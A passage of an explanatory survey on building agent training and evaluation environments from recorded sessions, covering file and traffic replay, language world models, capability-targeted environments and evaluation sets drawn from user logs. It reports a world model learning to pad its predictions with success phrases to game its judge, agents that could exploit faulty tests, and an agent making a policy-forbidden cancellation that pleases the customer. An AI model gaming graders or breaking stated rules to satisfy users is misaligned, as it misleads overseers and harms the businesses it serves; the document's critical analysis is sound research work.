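The second model also had a better demonstrator, Qwen3.7-Max, which scores 74.5 on this benchmark by itself, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the value of reconstruction alone. The comparison is still a fair test of the whole method, because letting a stronger model retry an old task is one of the main reasons to rebuild it. A fairer test of the environment would have the original agents' models solve the tasks again in the rebuilt workspaces.

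The third and fourth rows are a closer comparison, since both use the same teacher and requests. Completing the workspaces added 4.2 points. In the bare workspaces, the teacher often spent its effort repairing missing files before it could start the task, and the smaller model learned from those repairs too. So the invented files helped, whether or not they resembled the originals.

Adding multi-round sessions to the last row's data left the Terminal-Bench score about the same, at 58.1. The full mixture raised the main score on EvoCode-Bench v2, where requests build on one another, from 6.3 to 20.1.

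A competing method, RST, trained the same 27-billion-parameter model on 37,500 tasks generated from verified seed tasks. On the slightly older Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 41.6 before training, 49.4 with RST, and 52.8 with the full Terminal-Universe mixture. Much of the gain therefore seems available without traces, although the RST score comes from RST's own report and the two methods differ in more than the source of their environments.

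Wu and colleagues also tested whether adding workspaces, tasks or solutions raises the score most. With 17,558 workspaces, each with one task and one solution, the score was 53.2. Doubling the workspaces raised it to 56.0, while doubling the tasks per workspace raised it to 53.8 and doubling the solutions per task raised it to 53.9. They conclude that new environments help most.

That may be right, but the spread across runs was 4.1 for the starting pool, 3.3 for more workspaces, 3.3 for more tasks and 2.4 for more solutions. If the spread is a standard deviation, dividing it by √6 gives the standard error of a six-run average. The 2.8-point gain from doubling the workspaces then has a standard error of about 2.1, and its 2.2-point advantage over doubling the tasks has one of about 1.9. Differences of that size often arise by chance. The 4.2 points from completion have a standard error of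 about 1.5, and the gap between imitating and re-solving is about twelve times its standard error. The runs also seem to be repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. If the result holds, it favors developers with many different users, since each new project adds an environment.

The results are also limited as evidence for the batch loop because the traces came from public collections of agent runs. SWE-smith, which supplied 95,851 of them, creates its tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Real customers' requests are vaguer, and their projects contain private services that no public trace would include. However, Wu and colleagues found that richer traces produced richer workspaces, and that combining several sessions from one workspace recovers more than any single session. A coding product whose customers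 return to the same project every day has many such sessions.

The training also used only SFT, although the environments would allow reinforcement learning. Removing solutions that failed their tests barely changed the result for single-workspace tasks (56.4 with the filter, 56.0 without it), which suggests that SFT tolerates some bad demonstrations. This comparison is weak evidence about whether the tests are good enough for reinforcement learning, where a model practises against them many times and can learn to exploit errors in them.

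### Replaying a website from its network traffic

Websites keep most of their code on a server that visitors never see, so replaying file edits doesn't help rebuild them. A builder can instead record the traffic, saving each request the browser sends and the text, images and data it receives in response. Later, a local program intercepts the agent's requests and returns the stored responses, so the agent sees the real site without an internet connection.

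The main difficulty is recognising a request that has changed slightly. Suppose the recorded request for a search page contains the word "boots" and the time of day. The time is different on replay, so an exact match fails. The builder has to match requests on the search word and ignore the time. If the agent searches for "hats", the recording may contain no response to return.

Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple automated this work in *Weblica* (2026). An agent browses a site while the system records the traffic. The system then replays the session, notes which requests had no match in the recording, and compares them with the recorded requests to find the parts that changed. It uses those differences to write rules for that site, and it invents harmless replies for requests that don't matter, such as visitor statistics. The agent then attempts the task again with the network cut off,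 and only the sessions in which it succeeds become environments. This produced 15,600 cached environments with tasks. One AI model wrote the tasks and another performed them, so none of the sessions came from real users.

They compared these recordings with websites that a coding agent, Claude Code, had invented from scratch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using another model to judge success. The judge agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the model scored 28.6% before this training, 35.3% after training on recorded sites, and 39.2% after training on invented sites. Training on invented sites also gave the higher score on WebTailBench, 33.5% to 30.2%. Training on recorded sites did slightly better on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark, 35.8% to 34.2%, but repeated runs varied by about that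 much. First attempts at mixing the two kinds of site did no better.

Recordings of real websites make worse training material than invented sites, and one likely reason is that a recording can't respond to new actions. Kar and colleagues describe the recordings as static snapshots that give "a narrow and partial view of live websites". A recorded shop can show a product page, but if the agent puts two items in the cart where the recording had one, the stored reply is wrong. The invented sites store values like the number of items in the browser, so the cart works. Each invented site also came with at least ten tasks. *MintAct* (2026), a later project, adopted both kinds of environment but took its 10,000 reinforcement-learning tasks for the web from the invented sites alone.

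Both kinds are fast because they run locally. Kar and colleagues cut the delay after an action on their invented sites from about 1.5 seconds to 50–150 milliseconds, which made training 30–40% faster overall.

*TRACE: Trajectory Recording and Capture Environments*, which has not been peer reviewed, describes a similar tool for recording human experts. The tool is unrelated to the Stanford system of the same name. An expert performs a task once in an instrumented browser. During replay, the tool looks for a stored request with the same address, then for a similar one, and asks a language model to choose if several remain. This lets it handle requests that differ from the recorded ones, but it could also return the results for "boots" when the agent searched for "books". A language model also picks two intermediate steps, such as reaching a results page, so that an incomplete attempt can earn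 partial credit.

The tool captured six tasks in under 40 minutes, including a purchase on Amazon with a saved card, but no model was trained on them. Such recordings include logins, which the tool moves into a separate field so that a builder can replace them with dummy values before sharing the environment.

### Imitating the environment with a world model

A third approach keeps no working copy of the environment. A *language world model* reads the agent's command and writes what the environment would probably have returned. BREMEN did something similar when it fitted models of a robot's physics to logged data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), also from Alibaba's Qwen team (and unrelated to the AgentWorld proxy), covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software repositories, web search and phones. It predicts the next observation ô from the instructions c, the observations o so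 far and the actions a so far:

ôₜ₊₁ = f_θ(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

Here θ stands for the world model's weights, and the training target is the real environment's response. The model can therefore train on any log of actions and responses, without a task, a verifier or a reconstructed environment. The Qwen team used more than 10 million trajectories, drawn from its own sandboxes, public logs such as terminal recordings, and agent runs from developing earlier models.

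Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to continue recorded sessions. Responses that merely repeated the agent's request counted for little, since they reveal almost nothing about the environment.
2. It learned to reason explicitly before predicting, from 7,094 selected examples.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on 92,308 examples. A judge model compared each prediction with the real response, and fixed rules checked a portion of them.

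In the third stage, the world model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the team used the fixed rules, along with exact matching wherever an answer had only one correct form.

The larger of the two resulting models scored 58.71 out of 100 on a benchmark of 2,170 real environment responses, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the same base model without the special training. It did best on software repositories, at 68.49, and worst on search, at 37.82, because no model can infer a web page's contents from the query alone. Each benchmark item tests a single response and supplies the true history. In a simulated session, the model would have to build on its own earlier predictions, including the wrong ones.

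In the experiment closest to the batch loop, the Qwen team started with a small pool of real sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It reduced each session to a starting state and a request, then varied both to produce 4,000 simulated environments. A smaller agent trained in these environments by reinforcement learning improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-Plus, simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the improvement depended on the quality of the simulator.

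A second experiment used tasks that call outside tools. After training in the plain simulator, an agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the Qwen team gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, the score rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, a similar benchmark, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 with the plain simulator and to 33.8 with instructions. The instructions specified errors to inject, results to withhold, and the final state that a successful attempt should reach. They made the simulation both harder and better grounded, and it isn't clear which mattered more. The Qwen team attributes the plain simulator's poor results to insufficient grounding.

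For web search, the team used fictional worlds instead of imitating the real one, because a simulator that makes up plausible facts about real companies could teach the agent falsehoods. It wrote 1,000 worlds, each with its own database of invented facts, and told the simulator to "tease information without fully answering" in its search results, so that agents had to open pages and combine sources. On WideSearch, which tests real web searches, this raised the smaller agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 over the first 60 training steps, compared with 45.6 for training against a live search engine. Both agents initially opened 2.5 pages per task. This rose to 4.0 for the agent trained in the fictional worlds and fell to 1.5 for the one trained on the live engine, because real search results often contained enough of the answer.

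This result is encouraging for indirect training, but the invented environment beat the real one on only one skill and in a short run. A developer would also need to know whether the extra page-opening helps customers or only raises scores on a benchmark that rewards thoroughness.

Training a model to predict an environment's responses can also improve its own performance as an agent. The Qwen team trained a smaller model to predict single responses, without any tool use, and its score on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3 to 39.6. In one task, the trained and untrained versions got the same error from a mail server. The trained version correctly predicted that changing the server's routing wouldn't help, because the server rejected unknown recipients at an earlier stage, and it fixed the right setting. Developers whose traces are too incomplete to rebuild an environment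 can still use them for this kind of training.

A world model can also work from traces without training. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into a *worldbook*, a reference file of the available actions, recorded examples and rules that seem to explain them. Each rule links back to the sessions that support it. An agent then simulates the environment by consulting the worldbook and keeping notes on the current session.

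The simulator needs its notes because some actions produce no visible result. If an agent deletes report.txt, the terminal prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file must fail. The simulator records the deletion, and a separate program checks the change against the rules before accepting it. The simulator treats anything missing from its notes as unknown, so it doesn't assume that an unmentioned file is absent. Across seven environments, this method predicted single responses better than a model given an ordinary prompt. The tests of long interactions covered only two other environments, both text-based games. Long and colleagues measured how faithful the simulation was but did not train an agent in it.

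### What each method recovers and invents

The methods differ most when a new agent does something that the recorded one didn't.

| Method | What comes from the recording | What the builder or model adds | What happens after an unrecorded action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File replay and completion (Wu and colleagues) | Files the agent opened, before its edits | The remaining files, dependencies and tests | The command really runs, on partly invented files |
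| Traffic replay (Kar and colleagues) | The site's exact responses | Matching rules and replies to unimportant requests | The site may have no reply, or an outdated one |
| Trained world model (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | Patterns from millions of interactions, plus a starting state | Every response | The model guesses |
| Worldbook (Long and colleagues) | Examples and rules with links to their sources | Every response, within those rules | The model guesses, and a program checks the change of state |

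File replay has a clear advantage for code because a computer executes each action, so a deleted file stays deleted and a syntax error causes a real failure. Most of the invented content is fixed at the start, when a builder can inspect it. With a world model, every response adds invented content, which makes the environment flexible but much harder to check. Traffic replay requires the least invented content and is the most limited.

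The online shop's export would need more than one of these methods. File replay could restore the script, and an ordinary computer could run it. The payment service ran on someone else's server, so a completion agent would have to write a stand-in from what the trace shows of it. Recorded traffic would supply the real orders, but a log of model calls includes that traffic only if the agent printed the responses. A world model could simulate the payment service, but it might mistakenly return order 101 twice, and a test that counts rows would then fail a correct solution.

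## Experiments that turn recurring failures into targeted training tasks

A developer who rebuilds the session in which the online shop's agent exported only the first page of orders gets one task. If the logs contain hundreds of sessions in which an agent mistook the first page of a list for the whole list, the developer could write a program that generates new paginated services. A model could then practise checking for a second page without anyone needing the shop's private code. TRACE automates this, creating one practice environment for each recurring weakness.

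The argument for targeted training tasks is that the score on a whole task carries little information. An agent that finds the right customer and then cancels the wrong flight gets the same zero as an agent that never finds the customer. *TRACE* therefore works with *capabilities*. A capability is one or more actions that an agent must perform to succeed on some set of tasks, such as retrieving the correct customer record before changing a booking. If an environment mostly tests one capability, the cause of a zero is much clearer.

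### Finding the weaknesses behind the failures

The system starts with a batch of runs by the model it is going to train, each marked as a success or a failure. A language model reads the tool calls, the tool results and the final answers, and draws up a list of candidate capabilities with fixed names and descriptions. It then goes through every run again and gives each capability one of three labels:

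- *not applicable*, if the task didn't need it
- *present*, if the task needed it and the agent exercised it
- *lacking*, if the task needed it and the agent didn't exercise it

The labels give two numbers for each capability. The *contrastive gap* compares how often the capability is lacking in failed and successful runs, counting only runs that needed it. The *coverage* is the share of all failures in which it is lacking.

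gap = (failures lacking it ÷ failures needing it) − (successes lacking it ÷ successes needing it)

coverage = failures lacking it ÷ all failures

*TRACE* keeps a capability if its gap is at least 0.20 and its coverage is at least 0.10. Suppose 80 of 100 failures needed a capability and 40 of those lacked it, while 50 of 60 successes needed it and 5 of those lacked it. The gap is the difference between the two rates of lacking it, 40/80 − 5/50 = 0.40. The coverage is the share of all failures that lacked it, 40/100 = 0.40, so the system keeps the capability.

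If 24 of those 50 successes had lacked the capability, the gap would have been only 0.02. Agents would have succeeded about as often without the capability as with it, so the system would drop it. The Stanford team gives ambiguous tasks and labelling errors as typical causes of this pattern. The coverage threshold is harder to defend for a deployed product. Suppose only 8 failures needed a capability, all 8 lacked it, and no success lacked it. The gap is then 1.00, the maximum, but the system discards the capability because its coverage is only 0.08. If the capability is checking for a backup before deleting a database, a developer would presumably want to train it anyway.

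By definition, no successful run can lack a necessary capability, so the 5 successes labelled as lacking it in the example must be labelling mistakes or cases where the capability was merely useful. Their share of the successes, 0.1, estimates the labeller's false-alarm rate e. If the labeller raises false alarms equally often in failures, and q is the true share of failures lacking the capability, then the measured share is q + (1 − q)e. A measured share of 0.5 gives q = 0.44, so the gap of 0.40 is a slight underestimate. However, a labeller that can see that a run went badly may look harder for something missing, which would raise the false-alarm rate in failures and widen the gap for every capability.

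The Stanford team ran the analysis ten times on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Each run took about five minutes. The analysis identified three capabilities in all ten runs and a fourth in eight. *TRACE* gives an example of each capability.

| Capability | What the untrained agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Structured data reasoning | Misread which of several prices was the economy fare, so the payment kept failing |
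| Multi-step task completion | Cancelled the first of two reservations, then said goodbye without cancelling the second or changing a third |
| Precondition verification | Cancelled a basic economy ticket without checking the airline's rules, which didn't allow it |
| Tool-calling precision | Sent a refund to the customer's gift card instead of the original credit card |

These categories overlap because one failed run can lack several capabilities, and the gap doesn't show which missing capability caused the failure. For example, an agent that stops after the first of three requests also never reads the records or checks the rules for the other two.

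### Building an environment for each weakness

For each capability, a coding agent receives the capability's description and examples of failed runs, then writes a program. The program turns a random number, the *seed*, into a complete task with a customer, a database, a request and a correct outcome. The same seed always gives the same task, so a group of rollouts can start from identical conditions, and a new seed gives a new task. The tools have the same names and formats as the benchmark's.

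In the published example for structured data reasoning, the verifier applies the correct action to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's final database. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required facts. The agent scores 1 if both are right, 0.3 if only the database is right, and 0 otherwise.

These experiments depend on correctly deciding what counts as a failure. The Stanford team also used ToolSandBox, a benchmark for assistants that operate a simulated phone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to turn on wifi, but low battery mode blocks it. The untrained agent reports the error and stops. *TRACE* classifies this as a missing capability called permission error recovery, and defines the correct behavior as switching off low battery mode, turning on wifi and telling the user. The environment gives 60% of the reward for the service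 being on and 40% for the report. In its pseudocode, the agent's first message to the user ends the attempt, so an agent that asks whether it may switch off low battery mode loses the 60%.

Many phone owners would like to be asked before an agent acts. A benchmark's rules determine whether a refusal counts as a failure, but a developer working from deployment logs has to decide which refusals were failures. A system that trains on recurring failures will then apply that decision across thousands of rollouts.

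### Training the adapters and combining them

For each environment, the system trains a *LoRA adapter*, a relatively small set of extra weights used alongside the original model's frozen weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an adapter has about 1.6 billion parameters, 5.3% as many as the full model. Training uses GRPO, the group-comparison method, for up to 40 iterations per capability. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of ten attempts with two successes, the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success counts as +2 and each failure as −0.5.

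This leaves four adapters and one model. In the first version of *TRACE*, the base model read each task and chose one adapter or none. The revised version trains small *gates* inside the model that choose an adapter for each token (a word or part of a word), so one session can use several. The change raised the τ²-Bench score from 47.0% to 48.2%, or two more tasks out of 164.

Putting everything into a single adapter worked much less well. One adapter trained on all four environments together scored 40.9%, hardly better than the 40.3% from an adapter trained on one. Merging the four finished adapters arithmetically gave 39.6%. Imitating successful runs from the environments gave 37.8%, as did distillation from the four adapters into one. About half of the headline gain therefore depends on keeping the adapters separate. A developer that wants to ship one set of weights should probably look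 at the 40.9%, which is only five tasks better than training directly on the benchmark. (A larger model trained in full, instead of through an adapter, might have room for all four skills at once, but the experiments don't test that.)

### How much the targeting adds

The Stanford team tested two models on τ²-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

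| Method | τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | τ²-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 32.9 | 26.0 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| Imitating varied public agent traces | 32.3 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 68.4 |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the benchmark | 37.8 | – | 53.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning in general-purpose invented environments | 38.4 | – | – | – |
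| SWE-RL, a reinforcement-learning method for software tasks | – | 32.6 | – | 70.4 |
| Prompt optimisation | 39.6 | 31.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
| One targeted environment | 40.3 | 36.6 | 55.4 | 71.0 |
| All targeted environments | 48.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 73.2 |

The prompt-optimisation row may be the most useful one for a developer. The method, GEPA, refined the descriptions of the capabilities that TRACE had identified and added them to the agent's instructions. On τ²-Bench with the older model, this gained 6.7 points, compared with 15.3 for the full system. In the other three columns, it achieved about a third of the full system's gain. So a fair part of the benefit comes from the diagnosis, and a developer can get that part by editing a prompt, without releasing a new model.

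The gains with Qwen3.6-27B are smaller, at 9.1 points on τ²-Bench and 5.2 on SWE-bench, but a stronger model also has fewer failures to fix. The full system cut the older model's failures by a net 23% on τ²-Bench and 20% on SWE-bench, and the newer model's by 18% and 16%, so the benefit shrank less than the raw points suggest. However, the newer model without any targeted training beat the older model with all of it, by 1.8 points on τ²-Bench and 27 on SWE-bench. A developer that spends months fixing the current model's weaknesses may find that the next base model no longer has them. It should repeat the diagnosis on the new model before building anything, which it can do if it has kept its rebuilt tasks.

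Training took 5,120 rollouts on τ²-Bench, or 1,280 for each capability. *TRACE* reports that the system passed the final scores of both GRPO on the benchmark and GEPA with less than a quarter of the rollouts. GRPO was also unstable, falling to 35.4% at 3,840 rollouts before finishing at 37.8%. Besides these rollouts, the system needs the original runs, the labelling passes, a coding agent to write each environment and at least a hundred trial runs to check it.

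Some of these differences could be luck. On τ²-Bench, the full system solved 14 more of the 164 tasks than GEPA, a gap of 8.6 points. If the tasks are a sample of all the tasks one might set, and the two scores are independent, that gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in nine. Both methods faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise. The Stanford team repeated the test three times with random variation in the models' answers and got 46.1% (±3.2) for the full system, 38.0% (±1.7) for GEPA and 36.4% (±3.2) for GRPO. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky set of answers, but these intervals don't account for the choice of tasks in the benchmark. The gain over the untrained model is nearly three standard errors on τ²-Bench and five on SWE-bench, so it is unlikely to be due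 to chance.

The experiments also lack the control that would best isolate the effect of targeting, which is to train four adapters on four environments that the same generator builds for capabilities the model already has. The general-purpose environments in the table don't fill this role because they come from another project, with a different generator and different task quality. Some of the gain may therefore come from practising with the benchmark's tool formats, regardless of which capability the environments target.

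### From benchmark failures to users' failures

For SWE-bench, the weaknesses were identified and the environments generated using SWE-smith, a separate set of tasks. *TRACE* describes no such separation for τ²-Bench, and it describes the weaknesses as causes of failure on that benchmark. Most likely the team diagnosed the model on the same 164 tasks that it later used for testing. The generator would then have seen transcripts of failed test tasks and could have produced similar ones. Such overlap can't account for the whole result, because training directly on the benchmark with GRPO still did worse. But the SWE-bench figures are better evidence of how the method would do on new tasks.

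The team also tested its τ²-Bench adapters on ToolSandBox without further training. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.411 to 0.482, about half the gain from adapters trained for ToolSandBox itself, which scored 0.552. The number of perfectly solved scenarios rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129, compared with 26 for the dedicated adapters.

None of these failures came from real users. In the first version of *TRACE*, a copy of the untrained model played the customer. The agent that cancelled one reservation and said goodbye then exchanged pleasantries with that simulated customer until time ran out. A real customer with two more bookings to change would probably have mentioned them. Some of the failures the system found may therefore be rarer in deployment, and simulated customers can't reveal failures that only real ones provoke.

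The bigger difficulty is that deployment logs lack the reliable verdict a benchmark provides on every run. A developer has to infer success from what users do, and the contrastive gap is sensitive to errors in that inference. In the example with a gap of 0.40, suppose users fail to notice half of the failures, of every kind equally, so the log counts them as successes. Of the 50 remaining failures, 40 needed the capability and 20 of those lacked it, so the share is still 0.50. But among the recorded successes, 90 now needed it and 25 of those lacked it, so the gap drops to 0.22 and the capability is barely retained. If users miss all 40 of the failures that lacked the capability and notice the rest, the gap is −0.50, which would suggest that agents do better without it.

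The batch loop is likely to miss failures to verify preconditions. The airline's booking system didn't enforce the cancellation policy, so the agent's forbidden cancellation went through without an error message. The customer got what they had asked for, so nothing in their reaction would mark the session as a failure. An online loop would miss the failure too, and would reinforce it sooner by rewarding the agent for pleasing the customer. In the batch loop, a developer can catch such cases by having a person or another model check a sample of apparently successful sessions against the written policy before computing any gaps.

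### Choosing which tasks to practise

After choosing the capabilities, a developer has to decide on a *curriculum*, which is the set of tasks to use and their order. The batch loop has an advantage here, because in the online loop users choose the tasks and each task arrives once.

The simplest rule selects tasks by difficulty. *TRACE* instructs its environment generator to create tasks that the untrained model passes 30–60% of the time and advises against pass rates above 80% or below 15%. Its released code accepts 20–60%. Difficulty matters because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the model passes a task with probability p and the score is 0 or 1, all attempts in a group of eight get the same score with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

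| Chance of passing | Groups of eight with no signal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 64 | 88% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 15% | 27% |
| 45% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The first row matches the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for much larger groups.

If the model always passes half of an environment's tasks and always fails the other half, its average success rate looks ideal at 50%, but no group provides any training signal because the scores within it are identical. The generator's instructions therefore also require scores to vary within more than 60% of groups. They recommend partial credit so that an agent that takes the right action but reports it badly scores differently from one that does nothing right.

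These checks happen once, on the untrained model. As the model improves from 45% to 90% on an environment, the share of wasted groups grows from 1% to 43%, and the developer should make the tasks harder or move on. The structured-data environment picks task types in proportion to how often the model originally failed them, but those weights also stay fixed, and they are skewed, as any sample of failures is. Cursor also selected by difficulty, giving hard tasks a larger share of Composer 2's training.

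Selection that adapts during training is older than language-model agents. Prioritized level replay, a method from 2021, trained agents on video games whose levels a program generates from seeds, much as TRACE generates customers. After each attempt, the method scored the level by how far the agent's predictions of its future reward had been from what happened. It then chose which old level to replay with probability

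P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(level) + ρ · P_stale(level)

P_score favors levels with large prediction errors, P_stale favors levels that the agent hasn't visited for a while, and ρ sets the balance. In the simplest setting, the highest-scoring level gets weight 1, the next 1/2 and the next 1/3, so with three levels P_score is 55%, 27% and 18%. P_stale is included because each score dates from the agent's last visit to that level. If the agent has since learned or forgotten how to jump, the level may now be easier or harder for it.

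GRPO doesn't predict future reward, so that score isn't available. The natural substitute is the variance of the group's results, p(1 − p) for pass rate p, which is largest when the model passes half the time. Like any rule based on difficulty, it can keep selecting tasks the model learns nothing from. If a rebuilt environment has a faulty test that passes at random on half of all attempts, the variance stays at its maximum and the rule keeps choosing that environment.

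A rule based on *learning progress* avoids this by favoring tasks on which the success rate is rising. The task with the faulty test shows no progress and is no longer selected, while a task that has gone from 10% to 20% gets more practice. But progress is hard to measure from a few attempts. With eight attempts before and eight after, at success rates near 15%, the difference has a standard error of about 18 points, which is larger than a real improvement of 10. Reducing the error to 3 points takes about 280 attempts each time.

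Few developers would run 280 attempts on a single rebuilt session just to decide whether to continue with it. A seeded generator makes the measurement practical, because the 280 attempts can be 280 different customers who all need the same capability, and the model trains on them at the same time. Grouping failures by capability therefore helps even if the groups are somewhat arbitrary, provided that progress on one task in a group comes with progress on the others. That condition fails if one capability covers several skills. "Structured data reasoning," for example, includes reading a price list and matching a product variant, and a model could improve at the first while getting worse at the second, with no visible progress overall.

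## Evaluation sets made from real user sessions

A model can keep improving on its training tasks without getting better at anything else. An A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, can show whether this has happened. According to *REAP* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building tests from a production coding assistant's logs, A/B tests take weeks to give a statistically reliable answer, and users may get worse help in the meantime. Developers therefore also want test tasks that they can run before release. The online loop needs them too, since Jackson and colleagues run test suites on each new version before deploying it.

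### Why public benchmarks mislead

The easiest tests to use are public benchmarks, but Cursor found that scores on them often track a model's real usefulness only loosely. One reason is leakage. Public benchmarks draw on open-source repositories, which developers also use as training text, so a model may already have seen the solutions. (OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory.)

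Benchmark prompts also specify far more than a typical user would. The tests accept a narrow range of solutions, so they reject good ones unless the prompt spells out what they check. As a result, the model never has to work out what a vague request means.

Benchmarks cover few kinds of work. SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as computing chess moves. Among real requests in *SWE-chat*, the most common specific purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2%, ahead of writing new code and debugging, at 12.1% each. When an agent answers a question about code, it produces no code to test.

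### CursorBench

To avoid these problems, Cursor uses CursorBench, an internal benchmark made from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks.

In one task, an engineer reports that the second and third attempts at a scoring job succeeded but the program still ended with a "failed after 3 attempts" error. The engineer points to a section of one file and to the production logs, and asks for a fix. The logs also contain warnings from unrelated services. The fault is in esbuild, a tool that converts newer code into an older form, and not in the engineer's own code. The converted program doesn't clear its record of an error between attempts, so it raises an early error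 again after a later attempt has succeeded.

Cursor updates the benchmark to keep it relevant as its engineers' habits change. The median task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first, and more of the tasks involve running long commands, monitoring experiments or analysing data. Scores on different versions aren't comparable, so older models have to be retested on the new one. On the third version, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%.

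CursorBench also separates models that look similar on public tests. Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor built it from, by 25.3 points on CursorBench but by only 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual in the same harness. CursorBench may measure skills that the public benchmark misses, but some of the larger gap may come from familiarity with the format, because Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks resembling its own product's sessions. Familiarity can't fully explain high scores, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than Composer 2, at 63.9%.

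Nobody outside Cursor can check these results, because the benchmark is private. Cursor's engineers are also unusual users, since they build a coding tool for a living and have production logs available, which the developer at the online shop probably doesn't. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, suggest that such differences matter. They collected 4,782 sessions from professional engineers using JetBrains code editors and studied the third that had at least three user messages. In these sessions, the engineers switched between asking questions, planning, reviewing, refactoring and running things. Samples of long sessions from three public collections had markedly different lengths and mixtures of tasks, so no one collection is realistic for everybody. Slinko and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers should state which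 use it represents. By that standard, CursorBench is a good test of how a model would serve Cursor's engineers, but a less certain guide to how it would serve the company's customers.

### Public collections of coding sessions

Researchers without a product of their own depend on sessions that developers choose to publish. *SWE-chat*, a dataset from Stanford, collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves each session to a separate branch of the developer's public GitHub repository and links it to the resulting code. *SWE-chat* includes only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and uses automatic filters to remove names, email addresses and passwords. The sessions come from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the usage data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

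Publication is voluntary, which affects the sample in ways that are hard to measure. A model rated the sessions' success at an average of 73.2 out of 100. The Stanford team calculates that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and never captured, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

DataClaw is a less centralised program that converts a person's history with Claude Code, Codex and similar agents into a dataset, removes secrets and personal data, and uploads the result to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. DataClaw's *Export your coding agent conversations to Hugging Face as structured data* calls the program "a performance art project" and presents it as a protest against Anthropic's data policies. By June 2026, *SWE-Together* had drawn 2,228 sessions from 32 contributed datasets. Contributors choose what to upload, so they probably hold back sessions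 that went embarrassingly wrong or involved an employer's code.

### When the new agent takes a different path

*REAP* builds its tests only from sessions with a single user message. This makes the tests easy to rerun but leaves out much of what users do. In *SWE-chat*, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3%.

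Conversation also makes tasks harder. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and replaced the full description with a simulated user who starts vaguely, inspects the agent's files and reveals the requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% with the simulated user, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. When a model labeled the causes of failed runs, about 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agents were not responsible for all of the drop.

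Their simulated user works from a benchmark's list of requirements and doesn't represent a particular person. Replaying a real session is harder because the recorded messages were written in response to what the original agent did. In the online-shop session, the developer's second message complains that everything after the first 100 orders is still missing. If a new agent notices the paging problem at once, that message is false and would confuse it. If the agent stops after two pages, the missing orders start at 201, so the message would mislead it.

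### Sending the recorded messages at the right time

*SWE-Together*, from Meta, keeps the recorded user's requests and their order, but a language model decides when to make each one. After each of the agent's turns, the model reads a summary of what the agent did, an analysis of the original session, and its own earlier decisions. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to check something outside the code. In the shop example, it would not complain about missing orders if the new agent had already fixed the problem.

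The benchmark started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and ended with 109 tasks, slightly under 1%. Selection favored sessions with several real user messages and substantial edits by the agent, in public, fairly mature repositories. It excluded sessions whose main result depended on anything outside the repository, such as private passwords or live services. *SWE-chat* supplied 48 of the final tasks and DataClaw 29.

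For each task, a model writes a weighted list of goals before seeing any new agent's solution. A judge then inspects the agent's final code and decides which goals it meets. A run passes if those goals carry at least 85% of the total weight. The Meta team ran seven models twice on every task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, passed 40%.

The team could extract a solution from the original session for 93 tasks, and those solutions passed only about 78% of the time. About 35% of the goals they missed were about process, such as explaining a change to the user, and no code change can meet those goals. So agents also lose points for reasons unrelated to their code.

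*SWE-Together* also measures how much steering an agent needs:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something is wrong

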